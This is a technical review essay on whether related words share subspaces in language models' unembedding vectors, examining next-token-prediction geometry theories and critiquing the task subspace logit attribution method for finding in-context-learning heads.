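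Saglam and colleagues computed the difference Δ between a model's average hidden states with and without an instruction to think step by step. When they added a multiple of Δ to the state after the last layer, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral Small 3 reasoned step by step in some answers without the instruction. Apart from the final normalisation, adding Δ to this state changes the logit of each token t by w_t · Δ, where w_t is the token's unembedding vector. Tokens that open a worked solution must therefore have larger inner products with Δ than those that open a direct answer, but their unembedding vectors do not have to lie in a shared low-dimensional subspace.

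The number of dimensions that hidden states occupy depends on the choice of coordinates, and Park, Choe and Veitch pointed out that training does not determine this choice. A change of coordinates preserves linear separability, but it can increase the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance by stretching directions in which the states vary little.

Applying these findings to unembedding vectors would require a measurement that connects the two. One could collect final hidden states at positions where a physics word comes next and find their leading components. One could then compute what share of the squared length of other physics words' unembedding vectors lies in the subspace those components span, using equally frequent words from another field as a control. If the share were high only for physics words, and the subspace had few dimensions, the result would support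 reading (c).

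## Why next-word training could produce shared subspaces

Words that can follow the same phrases need unembedding vectors that have high inner products with the same final states. After "The film was", for example, a model must give "good" and "bad" much higher logits than "cat". Orthogonal vectors can do this, but they require a longer state than overlapping ones. If the vectors for "good" and "bad" are orthogonal and have length 1, the state h = 10(w_good + w_bad) gives both words a logit of 10 and has length 14.1. If the two vectors are identical, a state of length 10 is enough. In general, giving k words the same logit takes a state √k times as long when their unit vectors are orthogonal as when they are identical. Any pressure to keep vectors short therefore favours overlap between words that appear in the same contexts.

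### Word and context vectors as free parameters

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that studied Gaussian concept vectors, develop this intuition into a theory in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*. They leave out the network and treat the final state of each context as a free parameter, trained along with the word vectors. This "unconstrained features model" represents a network powerful enough to map any context to any state.

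Suppose the training text has V different words and m different contexts, and p_jt is the fraction of the time that word t follows context j. The word vectors are the rows of W, the context states are the columns of H, and the logits are the entries of L = WH. Training minimises

cross-entropy(WH) + (λ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²)

The cross-entropy reaches its lowest possible value, the entropy of the text, only if the model reproduces every p_jt exactly. Most words never follow a given context, so their p_jt is zero, but softmax gives a word zero probability only if its logit is infinitely far below the others. The vectors therefore grow without limit as the penalty λ shrinks towards zero, and the theory concerns the direction in which they grow.

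The penalty settles this direction. Among all ways of writing a given L as WH, the smallest value of ½(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) is the nuclear norm of L, which is the sum of its singular values. Penalising this sum favours matrices of low rank. For d ≥ V, Zhao and colleagues prove that

L ≈ L_in + c · L_mm, where c grows without limit as λ → 0

L_in stays finite and accounts for how often words follow each context. If "good" follows "The film was" nine times as often as "bad", L_in contributes a logit difference of log 9, or about 2.2, between them. L_mm separates the words that can follow a context from those that cannot. It is the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm for which, in every context, all allowed words have the same logit, which is at least 1 higher than that of any other word. It therefore depends on which words follow which contexts, but not on how often.

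A support matrix S records this information, with S[t, j] = 1 if word t ever follows context j and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average gives the centred matrix S̃. Like subtracting the common mean from the unembedding vectors, this has no effect on the predictions. S̃ always satisfies the two conditions on L_mm, though another matrix may satisfy them with a smaller nuclear norm. When S̃ is the best solution, its singular value decomposition fixes the geometry of the word vectors:

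S̃ = UΣVᵀ, and W points in the direction of UΣ^(1/2)Q, where Q is a rotation

Apart from this rotation and an overall scale, word t has the coordinate √σ_k × U[t, k] along axis k.

The penalty thus also determines the angles between word vectors, so ordinary inner products in this model are meaningful without whitening. Park, Choe and Veitch pointed out that predictions alone don't determine these angles.

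### Good, bad, cat and dog

In an example with four words and two contexts, "The film was" can be followed by "good" or "bad", and "She fed the" by "cat" or "dog". Both columns of S have an average of ½, so every entry of S̃ is ½ or −½, and the second column is minus the first. S̃ therefore has a single axis, on which "good" and "bad" have coordinates of one sign and "cat" and "dog" have coordinates of the opposite sign. The vectors for "good" and "bad" point in the same direction, even though the words are antonyms, because predicting the text doesn't require a large difference between their logits.

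We now add a context that allows only "good", such as "So far, so". Its column averages ¼. The table shows S̃ and its two singular vectors for words, which have singular values of 1.52 and 0.66.

| | "The film was" | "She fed the" | "So far, so" | Strong axis (1.52) | Weak axis (0.66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | ½ | −½ | ¾ | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| bad | ½ | −½ | −¼ | 0.36 | −0.79 |
| cat | −½ | ½ | −¼ | −0.49 | 0.10 |
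| dog | −½ | ½ | −¼ | −0.49 | 0.10 |

The strong axis still separates the adjectives from the animals, and the new, weaker axis separates "good" from "bad". In this small case, S̃ passes Zhao and colleagues' test for having the smallest possible nuclear norm, so the decomposition gives the exact solution.

But sharing an axis does not guarantee much overlap. With these three contexts, the cosine between "good" and "bad" falls from 1 to 0.04, because one of the three now allows only "good". If ten different contexts allow either adjective, ten allow either animal and one still allows only "good", the cosine is 0.52. With a hundred contexts for each pair, it is 0.82, and the span of "bad" captures 67% of the squared length of "good". The theory thus explains why antonyms can have overlapping vectors, but how much they overlap depends on how many contexts make them equally likely.

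Next-word training does not give groups of words their own subspaces unless some words share contexts more often than others. Suppose that, for some k, every possible set of k words is the allowed set of exactly one context. Zhao and colleagues show that all word vectors then have the same length and spread as far apart as possible, so no group shares a subspace of its own.

### Tests on small transformers

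Zhao and colleagues compared these predictions with real transformers, using TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They selected about 400 frequent five-word contexts with a vocabulary of 104 words. They trained a four-layer model with 128 dimensions until its loss was within roughly 0.0001 of the entropy of the text. The pattern of cosines between the learned word vectors closely resembled the pattern predicted from L_mm, and the resemblance grew during training.

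The words grouped mainly by grammar, as the theory would lead us to expect. Verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" had high cosine similarities with each other, and so did adjectives such as "clever", "furry" and "little". This adds to the concern that the 18 sentiment words in Yang and colleagues' test overlap just because they are adjectives.

A second experiment used 100 stories, a vocabulary of 128 tokens, about 100,000 contexts and a 12-layer model. Computing L_mm would have been too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a shortcut:

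WWᵀ ≈ S̃S̃ᵀ

Before centring, each entry of this product is the number of contexts that allow both words in a pair, so words that share more contexts should have more similar vectors. The cosines between the learned vectors again followed the predicted pattern.

But the shortcut exaggerates overlap. The exact solution is proportional to the square root of S̃S̃ᵀ, and leaving out the root gives strong axes too much weight. In the example with three contexts, the shortcut gives a cosine of 0.40 between "good" and "bad", while the exact solution gives 0.04. Zhao and colleagues also measured agreement with an index designed for comparing images. The index is sensitive to whether high and low cosines appear in the same places, so it is a reasonable test of the pattern but a poor test of how much of one word's vector lies in the span of others.

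### Singular vectors as concepts

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) interpret each singular dimension of S̃ as a concept, and a word's coordinate on that dimension as its association with the concept. In one artificial dataset, every sentence has the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest dimension separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals.

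Stronger axes should also appear earlier in training. To show this mathematically, Zhao and Thrampoulidis replace cross-entropy with squared error, so that the model fits S̃ directly:

minimise ‖S̃ − WH‖²

If the initial vectors are tiny and aligned with the singular axes, the time to learn axis k is proportional to 1/σ_k. In the example with three contexts, the model would take 2.3 times as long to learn the difference between "good" and "bad" as the difference between adjectives and animals. With a hundred contexts for each pair, it would take twenty times as long.

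The proof does not cover cross-entropy, but a two-layer transformer trained on the organism sentences behaved similarly. After 20 passes through the data, it distinguished contexts that called for an animal from those that called for a plant. It learned narrower categories, such as organisms that live in water, between passes 40 and 200.

The axes are harder to interpret in ordinary text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built S̃ for 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from TinyStories, and did the same for Wikipedia articles. Most individual axes had no clear meaning. They then grouped words by the signs of their coordinates on the five to seven strongest axes, which gives 32 to 128 possible groups. Some groups were mostly past-tense verbs, names, months or numbers. As in the transformer experiments, most of the recognisable groups were grammatical.

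These groups come from the matrix of the text, not from a trained model. For GPT-2, Zhao and Thrampoulidis instead took the singular vectors of the model's word matrix and again found recognisable groups. They did not compare them with the axes of S̃, because finding those axes would have taken too much computation. Both results are consistent with the theory, but neither tests whether a language model's axes match those of its training text.

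### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, study a related mechanism. They consider how often words appear near each other rather than which words follow a context. Their theory applies to word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from such statistics. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together within a window of 16 words, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of the individual words, the inner products of the vectors approximate

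M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_iP_j)/(P_ij + P_iP_j)

This is positive when two words appear together more often than chance.

The key assumption is that M_ij depends only on how far apart the words are in WordNet's hierarchy and decreases with distance. In English Wikipedia, the average value was close to 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance), so each extra step divides it by about 3.4. The main derivation leaves out individual pairs' deviations from this average.

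In a tree where every word above the bottom level has two children with identical branches below them, swapping the two branches under any word leaves all distances unchanged. This symmetry splits the eigenvectors of M into two kinds. Some give every word on the same level the same value. The others contrast the two branches under one word by giving corresponding words opposite values. They are zero everywhere else, because a word outside those branches is equally far from corresponding words in each, so their contributions cancel. Nava and Wyart prove that the largest eigenvalue belongs to an eigenvector of the first kind, and that the largest eigenvalue for a contrast at a high branching point is at least as large as the largest for a contrast at a lower one.

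Consider a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. Under the fitted formula, the main eigenvalues are as follows:

| Axis | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All words on the same side | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
| "Flower" against "tree" | 1.80 |
| "Bird" against "fish" | 1.80 |

The remaining three eigenvalues lie between 1.06 and 1.73. The order runs from coarse to fine, as predicted, but the words are far from lying in a low-dimensional subspace. The two strongest axes account for 45% of the total squared length, compared with 29% if all seven vectors were orthogonal and equally long. The span of the other six words captures only 8% of the squared length of "fish" and 22% for "plant". If these averages are typical, a clear hierarchy can exist even if reading (b) is false, since most of a word's vector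 lies outside the span of its relatives.

### The hierarchy in Gemma's unembedding vectors

Nava and Wyart tested the predicted axes on the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. They sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 trees for each root word, using only words that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. For each tree, they measured the overlap between the top k eigenvectors of the predicted inner-product matrix and the top k of the actual one. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace, and averages k/15 for random subspaces.

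The overlap was higher than in two controls. One gave the words vectors from elsewhere in the vocabulary, and the other shuffled the 15 vectors within each tree. The second control is much better than a comparison with random tokens because it keeps the same vectors, so the common mean, part of speech and general relatedness of the words cannot explain the result. The vectors must also reflect each word's place in the hierarchy.

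The main test used whitened vectors, but the result also held when Nava and Wyart only subtracted the mean, so whitening cannot explain the pattern. The alignment was much weaker in the middle-layer hidden states of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, though still above the controls. Unembedding vectors therefore seem to show this structure more clearly.

However, the test compares only the directions of the axes, not their strength. Suppose the 15 vectors kept their lengths but were almost orthogonal, with inner products equal to 1% of the predicted ones. The eigenvectors would be unchanged and the overlap with the prediction would be a perfect 1, even though the vectors for related words would have almost no direction in common. The result is good evidence that Gemma's vectors are organised by meaning, but it provides little evidence about reading (b) or (c).

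Nava and Wyart also built artificial vectors from the fitted formula alone and repeated Park and colleagues' test for right angles between a parent concept and the difference between child and parent. The cosines were again near zero, though they varied more than in Gemma. Nava and Wyart conclude that the right angles do not require a mechanism specific to hierarchy. This seems correct, especially as Golechha and colleagues obtained similar angles from a random matrix. They also say that function does not drive the organisation of word vectors, which goes further than their experiment supports. The experiment shows that co-occurrence is sufficient to produce the pattern, but it does not rule out other causes in a language model.

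### From the theory to trained transformers

Both theories predict that a group of related words will have a few strong axes that many members share, plus weaker axes for finer distinctions. Neither can predict how much of each vector lies on the strong axes without detailed statistics about the text. The strongest shared axes may be grammatical, in which case positive and negative reviews would differ mainly along weaker axes.

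Language models don't meet several of the theory's assumptions. Zhao and colleagues assume at least as many dimensions as words, but language models usually have far more tokens than dimensions. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suspect that a smaller model keeps the axes with the largest singular values, and a small synthetic experiment with squared error supports this. If they are right, having too few dimensions should increase overlap. In the example with three contexts, a one-dimensional model would keep only the strong axis, and "good" and "bad" would again point in the same direction. But nobody has proved this for cross-entropy, and a large model may need many weak axes to predict text well.

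Actual training also differs from the theory, which describes a model whose loss has almost reached the entropy of its training text. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that current language models do not reach this point. The theory uses a shrinking penalty to represent long training, which is a heuristic because the equivalence has been proved only for certain simpler problems. The theory also implies that the word vectors add up to zero, but Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found a large common mean in models trained with Adam, the usual optimizer.

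This explanation is weakest for contexts that occur only once. A passage of several hundred words rarely appears twice in a training text, so the support matrix usually records only one allowed word after it. Suppose the four-word vocabulary had four contexts, each followed by a different word. After centring, every pair of word vectors would have a cosine of −1/3, and "good" would be no closer to "bad" than to "cat".

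Shorter contexts help, because a model also learns to predict the next word from the first few words of each passage, and these beginnings recur more often. Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that this gives the support matrix a richer structure. But even in the 100-story experiment, where contexts were six tokens long, the entropy was 0.31, equivalent to choosing between about 1.4 equally likely tokens.

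A real transformer can also give "The film was" and "The movie was" similar final states, even if one precedes only "good" in the training text and the other only "bad". The vectors for "good" and "bad" would then need high inner products with nearly the same state, which could make them overlap. This may be the main reason for shared subspaces in large models, but the theory cannot describe this effect because it treats the states of different contexts as unrelated free parameters.

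## Attribution by projection onto the span of label words

Yang and colleagues developed task subspace logit attribution (TSLA) from direct logit attribution (DLA). DLA scores attention heads on individual words, so it does not depend on whether related words share a subspace.

### Direct logit attribution

DLA scores a head by w_t · a, the direct contribution of its output a to the logit of token t. The final normalisation rescales these contributions, but they still add up to the logit if we fix the normalisation scale at its value from the actual run. A single run therefore gives a score for every head. Researchers still use DLA widely. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits each head's contribution by the earlier token it came from, and *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a similar score to find heads that retrieve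 an answer without copying it literally.

The score covers only the direct path from a head to the output, but a head can also affect the answer by changing what later heads and MLPs write. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, reports that the late heads of a Gemma model had a direct logit attribution of zero, yet removing them still changed how strongly the model favoured the sign it wrote.

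Later components can also erase a contribution. In the small model that *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines, six of the eight heads in one layer together removed 90.7% of what an earlier head had written. DLA still counts the earlier head's full contribution, though little of it reaches the output. TSLA has the same weaknesses because it also measures only what a head writes directly.

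### Answer letters in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied DLA to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it multiple-choice questions with the options A, B, C and D, and looked for the components that make it write the correct letter. For each of the 5,200 heads and MLPs, they averaged the following score over 128 questions:

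net effect = (contribution to the correct letter) − (mean contribution to A, B, C and D)

Just 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced only these components' outputs with outputs from a different question, the model gave the other question's answer in most cases.

For single components, the direct effect only roughly predicted the total effect. One head in layer 24 had a total effect much larger than its direct effect, because later heads used its output to find the correct letter.

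Lieberum and colleagues also point out that their score assigns a net effect of zero to a head that raises the logits of all four letters equally, even though such a head may be why the model answers with a letter at all. They accepted this limitation because they wanted to know how the model chooses between the letters.

### Recognising a task and learning it

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) makes a similar distinction between task recognition, in which a model identifies a familiar task from the examples, and task learning, in which it learns a new mapping from inputs to labels. Yang and colleagues use the terms more narrowly. They define recognition as finding the set of possible labels, and learning as using the examples to choose the correct one.

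They describe two DLA scores for these functions and attribute both to Lieberum and colleagues. A head's recognition score is the sum of its contributions to all the labels, and its learning score is its contribution to the correct label. They see a fault in each:

- The recognition score depends on the choice of label words. For the letters A to D this hardly matters, because those are the only possible answers. But someone who sorts film reviews can use "favourable" and "unfavourable" instead of "positive" and "negative" without changing the task, and a head that raises the logits of the second pair may not raise those of the first.
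- The learning score leaves out competition between labels. A head that adds 2 to the logit of the correct label seems useful, but if it also adds 2 to every wrong label, it does nothing to help the model choose.

The second objection applies to plain DLA but not to the score that Lieberum and colleagues used, which subtracts the mean over the four letters. With k labels, this net effect equals (k − 1)/k times the head's average contribution to the correct label's lead over the wrong ones, so the factor is three quarters for four letters. TSLA's learning score has the same average lead in its numerator, so only its denominator is new.

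The idea that both functions have a geometric counterpart comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025). For a task with two labels, A and B, the paper proves that a model's accuracy cannot exceed the share of final states that the best flat boundary through the origin would classify correctly. The model reaches this limit if no other token has a higher logit than both labels and the direction that best separates the states is w_A − w_B. The first condition corresponds to recognition and the second to learning.

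In Llama2-70B, the hidden states for different labels became separable in the early layers and lined up with the label difference only later. Examples in the prompt improved accuracy mainly through this alignment. Much of it came from induction heads, which attend to what followed earlier occurrences of the current token and copy it. At the final colon of "Sentiment:", they copy the labels that followed earlier colons. These measurements all concern the labels in the prompt and don't require other words to share the labels' subspace.

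### The two TSLA scores

TSLA does require this. Let P be the projection onto the label span, y* the correct label and a the head's output. Yang and colleagues define

recognition score = ‖Pa‖

learning score = (average of a · (w_y* − w_y′) over all wrong labels y′) / ‖Pa‖

They compute both scores on prompts built from the first 50 queries of a dataset, sum them over the prompts, and rank the heads by the totals.

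The recognition score is the norm of the head's output after projection onto the label span. If that span contains the vectors of related words, the score should count output toward "favourable" even when the prompt uses "positive". Yang and colleagues support the score with the 18-word test and a theorem about random subspaces. The learning score measures how much of the head's output within the label span favours the correct label over the others.

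For example, suppose "positive" has the unembedding vector (2, 1, 0) and "negative" has (2, −1, 0). The correct label is "positive". One head writes (1, 0, 0) and another writes (0, 1, 1). The label span consists of all vectors whose third coordinate is zero.

| | Head writing (1, 0, 0) | Head writing (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to "positive" | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution to "negative" | 2 | −1 |
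| DLA recognition score (sum) | 4 | 0 |
| Part inside the label span | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| TSLA recognition score | 1 | 1 |
| TSLA learning score | 0 | 2 |

By plain DLA, the first head is the better one for "positive", with 2 against 1, though it raises "negative" just as much. TSLA gives it a learning score of 0. The second head raises "positive" and lowers "negative", and it scores 2. (Yang and colleagues state that the learning score always lies between −1 and 1. This holds only if the average difference between the correct and wrong labels' vectors has a length of at most 1, and here it is 2.)

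The recognition scores are more surprising. The second head leaves the sum of the two labels' logits unchanged, yet it has the same recognition score as the first. To see why, put the label vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix A, and let z = Aᵀa be the list of the head's contributions to the labels. The formula for the projection then gives

‖Pa‖² = zᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹z

In the example, this equals (z₁ + z₂)²/16 + (z₁ − z₂)²/4. A difference between the two contributions counts four times as much as a sum of the same size. This is because the label vectors are similar (their cosine is 0.6), so a head must write a longer vector to produce a given difference than to produce a sum of the same size.

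The formula implies that, for given label vectors, TSLA's recognition score depends only on the head's DLA contributions to the labels in the prompt, so it contains no further information about "favourable" or any other related word. DLA adds these contributions, so it gives high scores to heads that raise all labels. TSLA also gives high scores to heads that raise some labels relative to others and, because its score is a length and has no sign, to heads that lower all labels.

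In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found two groups among the heads that seemed to carry task information in three Pythia models, one that supported the correct answer and one that suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

### Removing the heads

Yang and colleagues tested TSLA on the six models and seven classification datasets introduced earlier, with eight examples in each prompt. They removed the highest-scoring 3% of heads, about 30 of the 1,024 in Llama3-8B. They measured accuracy and its upper bound, the task-recognition ratio, which is the share of answers that are one of the task's labels, whether right or wrong.

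Removing Llama3-8B's top recognition heads cut the share of its answers that were labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell accordingly. Removing the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of label answers by only about 10%, so the model still mostly answered with a label, but more often the wrong one. Yang and colleagues had predicted that removing the learning heads would bring the model close to random guessing, which would give an average accuracy of 40.48% on these datasets. The pattern also held when they removed anywhere from 1% to 10% of the heads.

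They then changed the examples in the prompt in three ways. The table summarises the results, averaged over the datasets.

| Change to the examples | Removing recognition heads | Removing learning heads |
|---|---|---|
| Letters of each text scrambled | Severe loss | Almost no effect |
| Labels replaced by digits | Little effect | Lower accuracy, as before |
| Labels exchanged ("positive" for "negative") | Accuracy close to zero | Accuracy rises |

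These results support the division of labour. When the texts are scrambled, there is no mapping to learn, so the learning heads cannot help. Exchanging the labels makes the examples show the wrong mapping, and the model does better without the heads that apply it.

The main result provides less evidence about subspaces. The top 3% of recognition heads in Llama3-8B are in layer 26 of 32 on average, and TSLA selected them because they write large components into the label span. Removing them should change the labels' logits considerably, since so few layers remain to compensate. The test also used the same labels that defined the span, so the result does not depend on where the vectors of other words lie.

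Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in Llama3-8B with heads chosen by plain DLA. Removing DLA's recognition heads lowered the ratio as intended, but removing its learning heads did not reduce the model to random guessing. Both DLA groups overlapped strongly with TSLA's recognition heads, which confirms that a head's high contribution to the correct label often just reflects a contribution to all labels. However, the comparison omits the net effect that Lieberum and colleagues used, which should avoid this problem, so it does not show whether dividing by ‖Pa‖ improves on subtracting the mean.

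### Adding the heads' outputs

Removing heads can show that a model needs them, but not that their output is enough. Yang and colleagues therefore averaged each top head's output over 50 prompts with examples, summed the averages across heads, and added the result to the last token's hidden state in prompts without examples. They did this halfway through the model, at layer 16 in Llama3-8B.

In the Llama models and Yi-34B, the vector from the recognition heads raised accuracy much more than the vector from the learning heads. In Llama3-8B, the recognition vector brought accuracy back to roughly the level the model reaches with examples. In the two Qwen models, the two vectors worked equally well. Yang and colleagues suggest that these models already recognise the tasks fairly well without examples, since their accuracy was above 20% from the start.

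The order reversed when the models had to write a positive or negative film review. A review has no fixed set of labels, so Yang and colleagues used the span of "positive" and "negative" to score the heads. Another language model rated the reviews, and for most models it rated those written with the learning heads' vector higher. In Yi-34B, adding a vector made the reviews worse. The result was similar for book reviews with more varied sentiment labels, such as "captivating" and "anticlimactic".

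Yang and colleagues also measured how adding each of the two vectors changes a hidden state. The recognition heads' output increased the share of the state's length inside the label span. The learning heads' output hardly changed this share but moved the state towards the correct label. This fits their description of recognition heads as aligning the state with the subspace and learning heads as rotating it within the subspace. But the scores select heads for almost exactly these properties, so the agreement is partly a result of how the heads were chosen.

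### Transfer between datasets

If recognition heads write into a subspace for sentiment, removing them should most harm performance on tasks with sentiment labels. Yang and colleagues identified the top 3% on SST-2, then removed them from the model when testing it on the other six datasets.

In the three Llama models, accuracy and the task-recognition ratio fell to near zero on MR, RTE and CB, and fell less on TREC and SNLI. The Qwen models showed a similar but weaker pattern. The MR result is unsurprising because MR has the same labels and prompt format as SST-2. RTE and CB use the labels "true" and "false", and CB also uses "maybe". These words are not sentiment adjectives, although "true" and "false" are opposites.

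The effect of removing the heads does not closely follow the label words. CB and SNLI have identical labels and prompt formats, but removing the heads hurt performance much more on CB in the Llama models. In Yi-34B, removing them had a large effect on SNLI but not on MR, even though MR shares its labels with the dataset used to find the heads. These differences would be hard to explain if the label span determined which heads matter.

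### Changing the label words

The experiment closest to the subspace claim concerns the first fault that Yang and colleagues found in DLA. They identified recognition heads with TSLA and with DLA on SST-2 prompts with the labels "positive" and "negative". They then changed the labels to "favourable" and "unfavourable" and removed the heads they had already chosen, this time the top 10%, or about 100 heads in Llama3-8B.

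In five of the six models (all except Qwen2.5-32B), removing TSLA's heads reduced accuracy and the task-recognition ratio for the new labels more than removing DLA's heads did. The gap was widest in the three Llama models. Yang and colleagues conclude that TSLA depends less on the choice of label words than DLA does.

That conclusion is reasonable for this pair of labels. The heads that TSLA finds are more important for a reworded version of the task, and this is useful for anyone who wants to locate such heads. But the shared subspace is only one possible reason. The explanation that Yang and colleagues have in mind has three steps:

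1. TSLA's heads write into the span of "positive" and "negative".
2. The vectors for "favourable" and "unfavourable" lie largely in the same span.
3. The heads therefore raise the logits of the new labels directly, and removing them lowers these logits.

The experiment doesn't measure the second step or the direct contribution in the third step. The earlier example shows why the second step matters. If "favourable" had the vector (2, 1, 1), 83% of the vector's squared length would lie in the label span, and the head that writes (0, 1, 1) would add 2 to the word's logit. If the vector were (1, 1, −3), only 18% would lie in the span, and the same head would subtract 2 from the logit. The head's recognition score is 1 in both cases.

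The digit experiment gives some evidence that meaning matters. When digits replaced the labels, removing the recognition heads had little effect. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the change in label space, which implies that they had found these heads using the original words. So the heads seem to matter for a pair of related words but not for unrelated symbols, as we would expect if related words shared a subspace. However, the digit result is not directly comparable with the label swap, because it is an average over seven datasets with 3% of heads removed, whereas the label swap used one dataset and removed 10%. Digits also differ from "positive" in much more than meaning, and a model may use other heads for them.

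### Other explanations for the label-swap result

TSLA's heads may be more important in general. If removing them also did more damage with the original labels than removing DLA's heads, a larger effect with the new labels would not be evidence of better transfer. Transfer depends on how much of each group's original effect remains after the swap. For example, if removing TSLA's heads lowers the ratio by 80 points with the old labels and 40 with the new ones, and removing DLA's heads lowers it by 40 and 20, TSLA's heads still matter more after the swap, but both groups have lost half of their effect.

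Some of the heads may copy whatever label the prompt contains. Such a head writes the vector for "positive" in one prompt and the vector for "favourable" in another, so removing it hurts performance in both cases, even if the two vectors are orthogonal. This could also explain why TSLA did better than DLA. Yang and colleagues found that TSLA's recognition heads overlap strongly with induction heads and pay more attention than other heads to the labels in the examples, while DLA's heads were only weakly associated with induction heads. The digit experiment counts against this explanation, because a head that copied any label would matter for digits too, although a head could copy words and not digits.

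A related possibility is that recognition heads serve almost any task. Yang and colleagues tested this with prompts that combine two tasks, such as "France, big → Paris, small". They ranked recognition heads separately for the set of capital cities and the set of adjectives, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.30 for the learning heads. Judging from the overlap they report, about half of the top 3% of recognition heads were the same for both tasks. Removing one task's recognition heads also considerably reduced performance on the other. Capital cities and size adjectives have little in common, so a shared semantic subspace is unlikely to explain this overlap. If the same heads matter for "Paris" and "small", we should expect them to matter for "positive" and "favourable" too.

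The correlation of 0.84 may be partly due to how the recognition score is calculated. The score is a length, so a head with a long output tends to score highly for any set of labels. Suppose one head's output is ten times as long as another's, and both have between 2% and 6% of their length in each label span. The first head then ranks higher for every task. The learning score removes this advantage by dividing by the length of the projection, which may be one reason its correlation across tasks is so much lower. Output length probably doesn't explain all of the 0.84 correlation, though, because Yang and colleagues also found that recognition heads have a larger share of their output in the label span than randomly chosen heads do.

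The model might also solve the task before it selects a word for the answer. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) proposes that models handle arbitrary labels in two steps. An inference function first finds the answer, and a verbalization function then maps it to the label the prompt requires. A head could write something close to "positive" during the first step, and later layers could turn this into "favourable". Removing the head would then hurt performance on the reworded task even if "favourable" lay entirely outside the span of the old labels. TSLA's recognition heads are so late in the model that only a few layers remain for this translation, so the explanation seems more plausible for the earlier heads on the list.

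Words that are split into several tokens are a problem here too, as in the 18-word test. If a model has to begin "unfavourable" with the token "un", the result is weak evidence about the vectors of sentiment words.

In a related test, Lieberum and colleagues compressed the value vectors of the heads that copy the correct letter into three dimensions, using only questions with the options A to D. The compressed version worked well for these four letters but poorly when they changed the labels. They suggest that the values represent the identity of each token, so a subspace fitted to four labels would overlap with the subspaces for other labels only by coincidence. This is only indirect evidence about the unembedding space, because value vectors are internal to a head, but it shows that a subspace can work well for the labels used to find it and poorly for similar ones.

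A more direct version of the label-swap test would keep the heads and remove only the part of their output that lies in the span of "positive" and "negative". The prompts would use single-token synonyms as the new labels. As a control, the experimenter would remove the part in the span of two unrelated, equally common adjectives. If the first change made the model stop using the new labels and the second did not, the shared span would be the likely cause, because a head that merely copies the new labels would keep everything it writes outside the old span. Reporting each head's direct contribution to the new labels would also help, and DLA can provide this without further runs of the model.

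## Assumptions behind label-span projection

TSLA uses the length of a head's output inside the label span to measure how much the head helps the model recognise its task. For this measure to be justified, related words must share geometry, and the span of only a few labels must also cover related words that the prompt leaves out. A large projection must be specific to those labels and make them more probable. The length must also be a property of the model rather than of the coordinates in which its weights are stored.

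### From 17 words to two labels

In Yang and colleagues' test, each sentiment word could draw on 17 others. On SST-2 and MR, the label span comes from "positive" and "negative" alone. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and every two sentiment words have the same cosine x. The span of k of them then captures this share of another one's squared length:

kx² / (1 + (k − 1)x)

| Cosine between any two words | Captured by 17 words | Captured by 2 words |
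|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 33% |

The weaker the resemblance, the more the result for 17 words overstates what two labels can do.

A low share also makes the recognition score a weaker guide to a head's effect on a missing word. If 14% of the squared length of "favourable" lies in the label span, the part outside the span is about 2.5 times as long as the part inside. What the head writes outside the span can then easily reverse its effect on the word's logit.

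The missing test would project sentiment words that are not labels onto the span of the two labels. An experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred sentiment adjectives that are single tokens and share no stem with either label, and subtract the mean of the whole vocabulary from every vector.
2. Project each adjective onto the span of "positive" and "negative", and record the share of its squared length that the span captures.
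3. Repeat this with control pairs in place of the labels. Each pair should consist of two opposites that express little approval or disapproval, such as "wide" and "narrow", with about the same frequency as the labels and the same cosine between them.
4. Project adjectives that have nothing to do with sentiment onto all of these spans too.

Step 4 checks for labels that overlap with unrelated words about as much as with the words they describe. If the label span captured 10% of sentiment adjectives and 9% of adjectives for shape and size, it would fit adjectives in general, even if the control pairs captured only 3% of either group.

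The experimenter should also report where in the label span the captured part lies, because a word can resemble either the sum of the two label vectors or their difference. "Delightful" should lie on the positive side of the difference and "dreadful" on the negative side. If the label vectors are equally long, their sum and difference are at right angles. A head that writes along the difference would then get a high recognition score but have no effect, through the label span, on words that resemble only the sum.

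Yang and colleagues can cite their label swap, in which heads they had found with "positive" and "negative" also mattered for "favourable" and "unfavourable". For someone who only wants to locate important heads, this matters more than the geometry. But the swap has other possible explanations, and it tested only one substitute pair, whose words share a stem. The gap between 17 words and the label span is also smaller for tasks with many labels, such as the book reviews in one of their steering experiments.

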